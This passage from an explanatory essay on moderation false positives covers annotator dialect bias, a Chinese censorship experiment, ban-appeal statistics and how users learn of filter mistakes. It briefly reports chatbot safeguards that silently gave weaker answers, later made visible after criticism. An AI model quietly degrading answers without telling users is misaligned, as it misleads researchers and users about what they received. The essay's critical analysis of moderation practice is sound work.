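Katsaros and colleagues acknowledge algorithmic bias as a risk of automated moderation, but they report only one overall accuracy figure, not separate figures for each dialect or group. Such a test can also miss bias entirely. If a word is friendly in one community but insulting elsewhere, annotators from outside may call it toxic. A classifier trained on their labels will flag the word, and similar annotators who check the classifier will agree with it. Twitter used equal numbers of male and female annotators,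 but this would not help if none of them knew the dialect. Katsaros and colleagues caution that many people might find a reply inoffensive even when several annotators call it toxic.

To find such errors, a platform would need annotators from the affected communities and a separate false-positive rate for each community. Measuring these rates is difficult because a platform often doesn't know which dialect an author speaks, and collecting that information creates a privacy risk.

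Procedures for exempting people from filters can also be uneven. In a 2025 report, Anthropic said that it manually vetted some users before exempting them from its output classifiers, examining factors including their organisation's legitimacy and information security. A large laboratory can document these more easily than somebody working alone. Anthropic says its current programme for security professionals has three levels of access. Companies on its enterprise plan can apply for any of them, but independent researchers can apply only for Defense Access.

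### Holding posts or deleting them in China

An experiment on Chinese social media covered both sites that hold posts before publication and sites that delete them later. For *Reverse-engineering Censorship in China* (2014), King, Pan and Roberts opened accounts on 100 sites in 2013 and submitted 1,200 posts written for the experiment. Some posts were about protests or other collective action, and others were about government policies and scandals. Some supported the government and others criticised it. The researchers randomly assigned the posts to accounts and checked from computers around the world which ones appeared.

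Two thirds of the sites held at least some posts for review. They held 40% of all the posts, and 63% of those never appeared. Sites therefore stopped about a quarter of the posts before publication and delayed another 15%, usually by a day or two. These rates would probably be lower for everyday posts, because the researchers chose topics that were already in the news and wrote half of the posts about collective action or closely related cases.

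Here a "mistake" means a decision that did not serve the censors' own aim, whether or not that aim was legitimate. They mainly wanted to suppress posts about collective action, which were about 20 to 40 percentage points more likely to be censored than posts on other topics. Criticizing the government did not clearly change a post's chance of being censored.

The automated holds served this aim badly. They caught posts about collective action only slightly more often than others, and for three of the four events the difference could have been due to chance. They also caught slightly more posts that supported the government than posts that criticised it. King and colleagues attribute this to crude keyword lists, since praise for an anti-corruption policy shares many words with a complaint about corruption.

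Human censors corrected most of these errors, so the holds had almost no influence on which topics the sites finally suppressed. The corrections took a lot of labour. A company that supplied the software advised the researchers to hire two or three censors for every 50,000 users, and from that ratio they estimated that Chinese internet firms employed 50,000 to 75,000 censors. The holds also hurt users whose posts were harmless, because a comment on breaking news is worth less two days later.

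Government-run sites held posts most often, while private sites tended to publish first and delete later. King and colleagues think the penalties explain this. A government employee who let a dangerous post through could lose their job immediately, but the state usually couldn't fire a private company's employee. Private sites also wanted as many posts as possible, to attract users. The two kinds of site differed in other ways, so the experiment doesn't prove this explanation, but the explanation is consistent with the cost formula. People who suffer for missed violations and lose nothing from false alarms will choose a low threshold, even if a higher one would be better for the public.

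### What can an appeal put right?

An author who is wrongly warned about a post can still send it, so she needs no appeal. If the platform wrongly deletes a post, its author can appeal, but the conversation may be over by the time a moderator reviews the case.

Appeals are also a poor measure of how many mistakes a service makes. Of the 1.45 million bans that Anthropic reported for the second half of 2025, only 3.6% led to an appeal, and 3.3% of the appeals succeeded. If Anthropic had wrongly banned the same share of those who did not appeal, it would have made about 47,000 mistaken bans, not just the 1,700 it reversed. The true number could be lower, because people who know they broke the rules have less reason to appeal. It could also be higher if reviewers wrongly rejected some appeals or many innocent users gave up without appealing.

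Chatbot users who have lost an answer want the filter to stop interrupting their work, and seldom want a ruling on that answer. Security professionals can apply to Anthropic for verification, and the company aims to respond within seven business days, according to its help page on its cybersecurity safeguards. Verification can help someone who analyses malware every week, but the wait is too long for a programmer who needs to fix a fault today.

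### Who notices a mistake?

A false positive is easier to correct if somebody knows about it.

| What happens to a harmless text | Who can notice | What that person can do |
|---|---|---|
| A warning appears | The author, at once | Send the text anyway |
| The site holds it for review | The author, if the site shows its status | Wait |
| The platform deletes it and says so | The author and people who had read it | Appeal or repost |
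| The platform hides it silently | Perhaps nobody | Nothing, unless the author finds out |
| A chatbot's answer stops, or another model takes over openly | The user | Reword the request or apply for verification |
| A chatbot gives a weaker answer without saying so | Perhaps nobody | Nothing, unless the user finds out |

The Chinese sites usually told authors when they held a post, but the software let each site's operator turn this notice off. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it said it would tell users whenever another model answered a flagged request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, but users could not see the safeguards against using Fable to develop cutting-edge language models. AI researchers objected, and the company told Fortune (2026) that it would make those safeguards visible too: "We made the wrong tradeoff, and we apologize". A researcher who gets a poor answer because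 of a hidden safeguard may blame the model or her own question, and if the answer is part of an experiment, she might draw a false conclusion from it.

A service can also ask authors whether a warning was wrong. Wikipedia editors who decline a Tone Check suggestion can say that it was irrelevant, and the Wikimedia Foundation planned to use the share who did so as its measure of false positives. This is better than counting every ignored warning as a false positive. Twitter users sent most warned replies unchanged, although annotators judged nearly all such replies toxic, so most of the ignored warnings were correct. But some authors will call a fair warning irrelevant, because they are not neutral judges of their own writing.

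A chatbot company gets complaints from users it wrongly blocked but rarely from those it wrongly helped, because usually only the person who wanted a harmful answer sees it. On a platform that hides posts silently, readers report insults the filter misses, but authors don't complain about posts they don't know were hidden. If both companies adjusted their thresholds based only on complaints, the chatbot's filter would become too lenient and the platform's too strict.

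To avoid this, a company can have people label random samples of flagged and unflagged texts. That works well for insults but poorly for very rare harms. In the example of a million texts, the classifier leaves about 998,000 unflagged, and 50 of those are harmful. People would have to read roughly 20,000 unflagged texts, on average, to find one harmful text.
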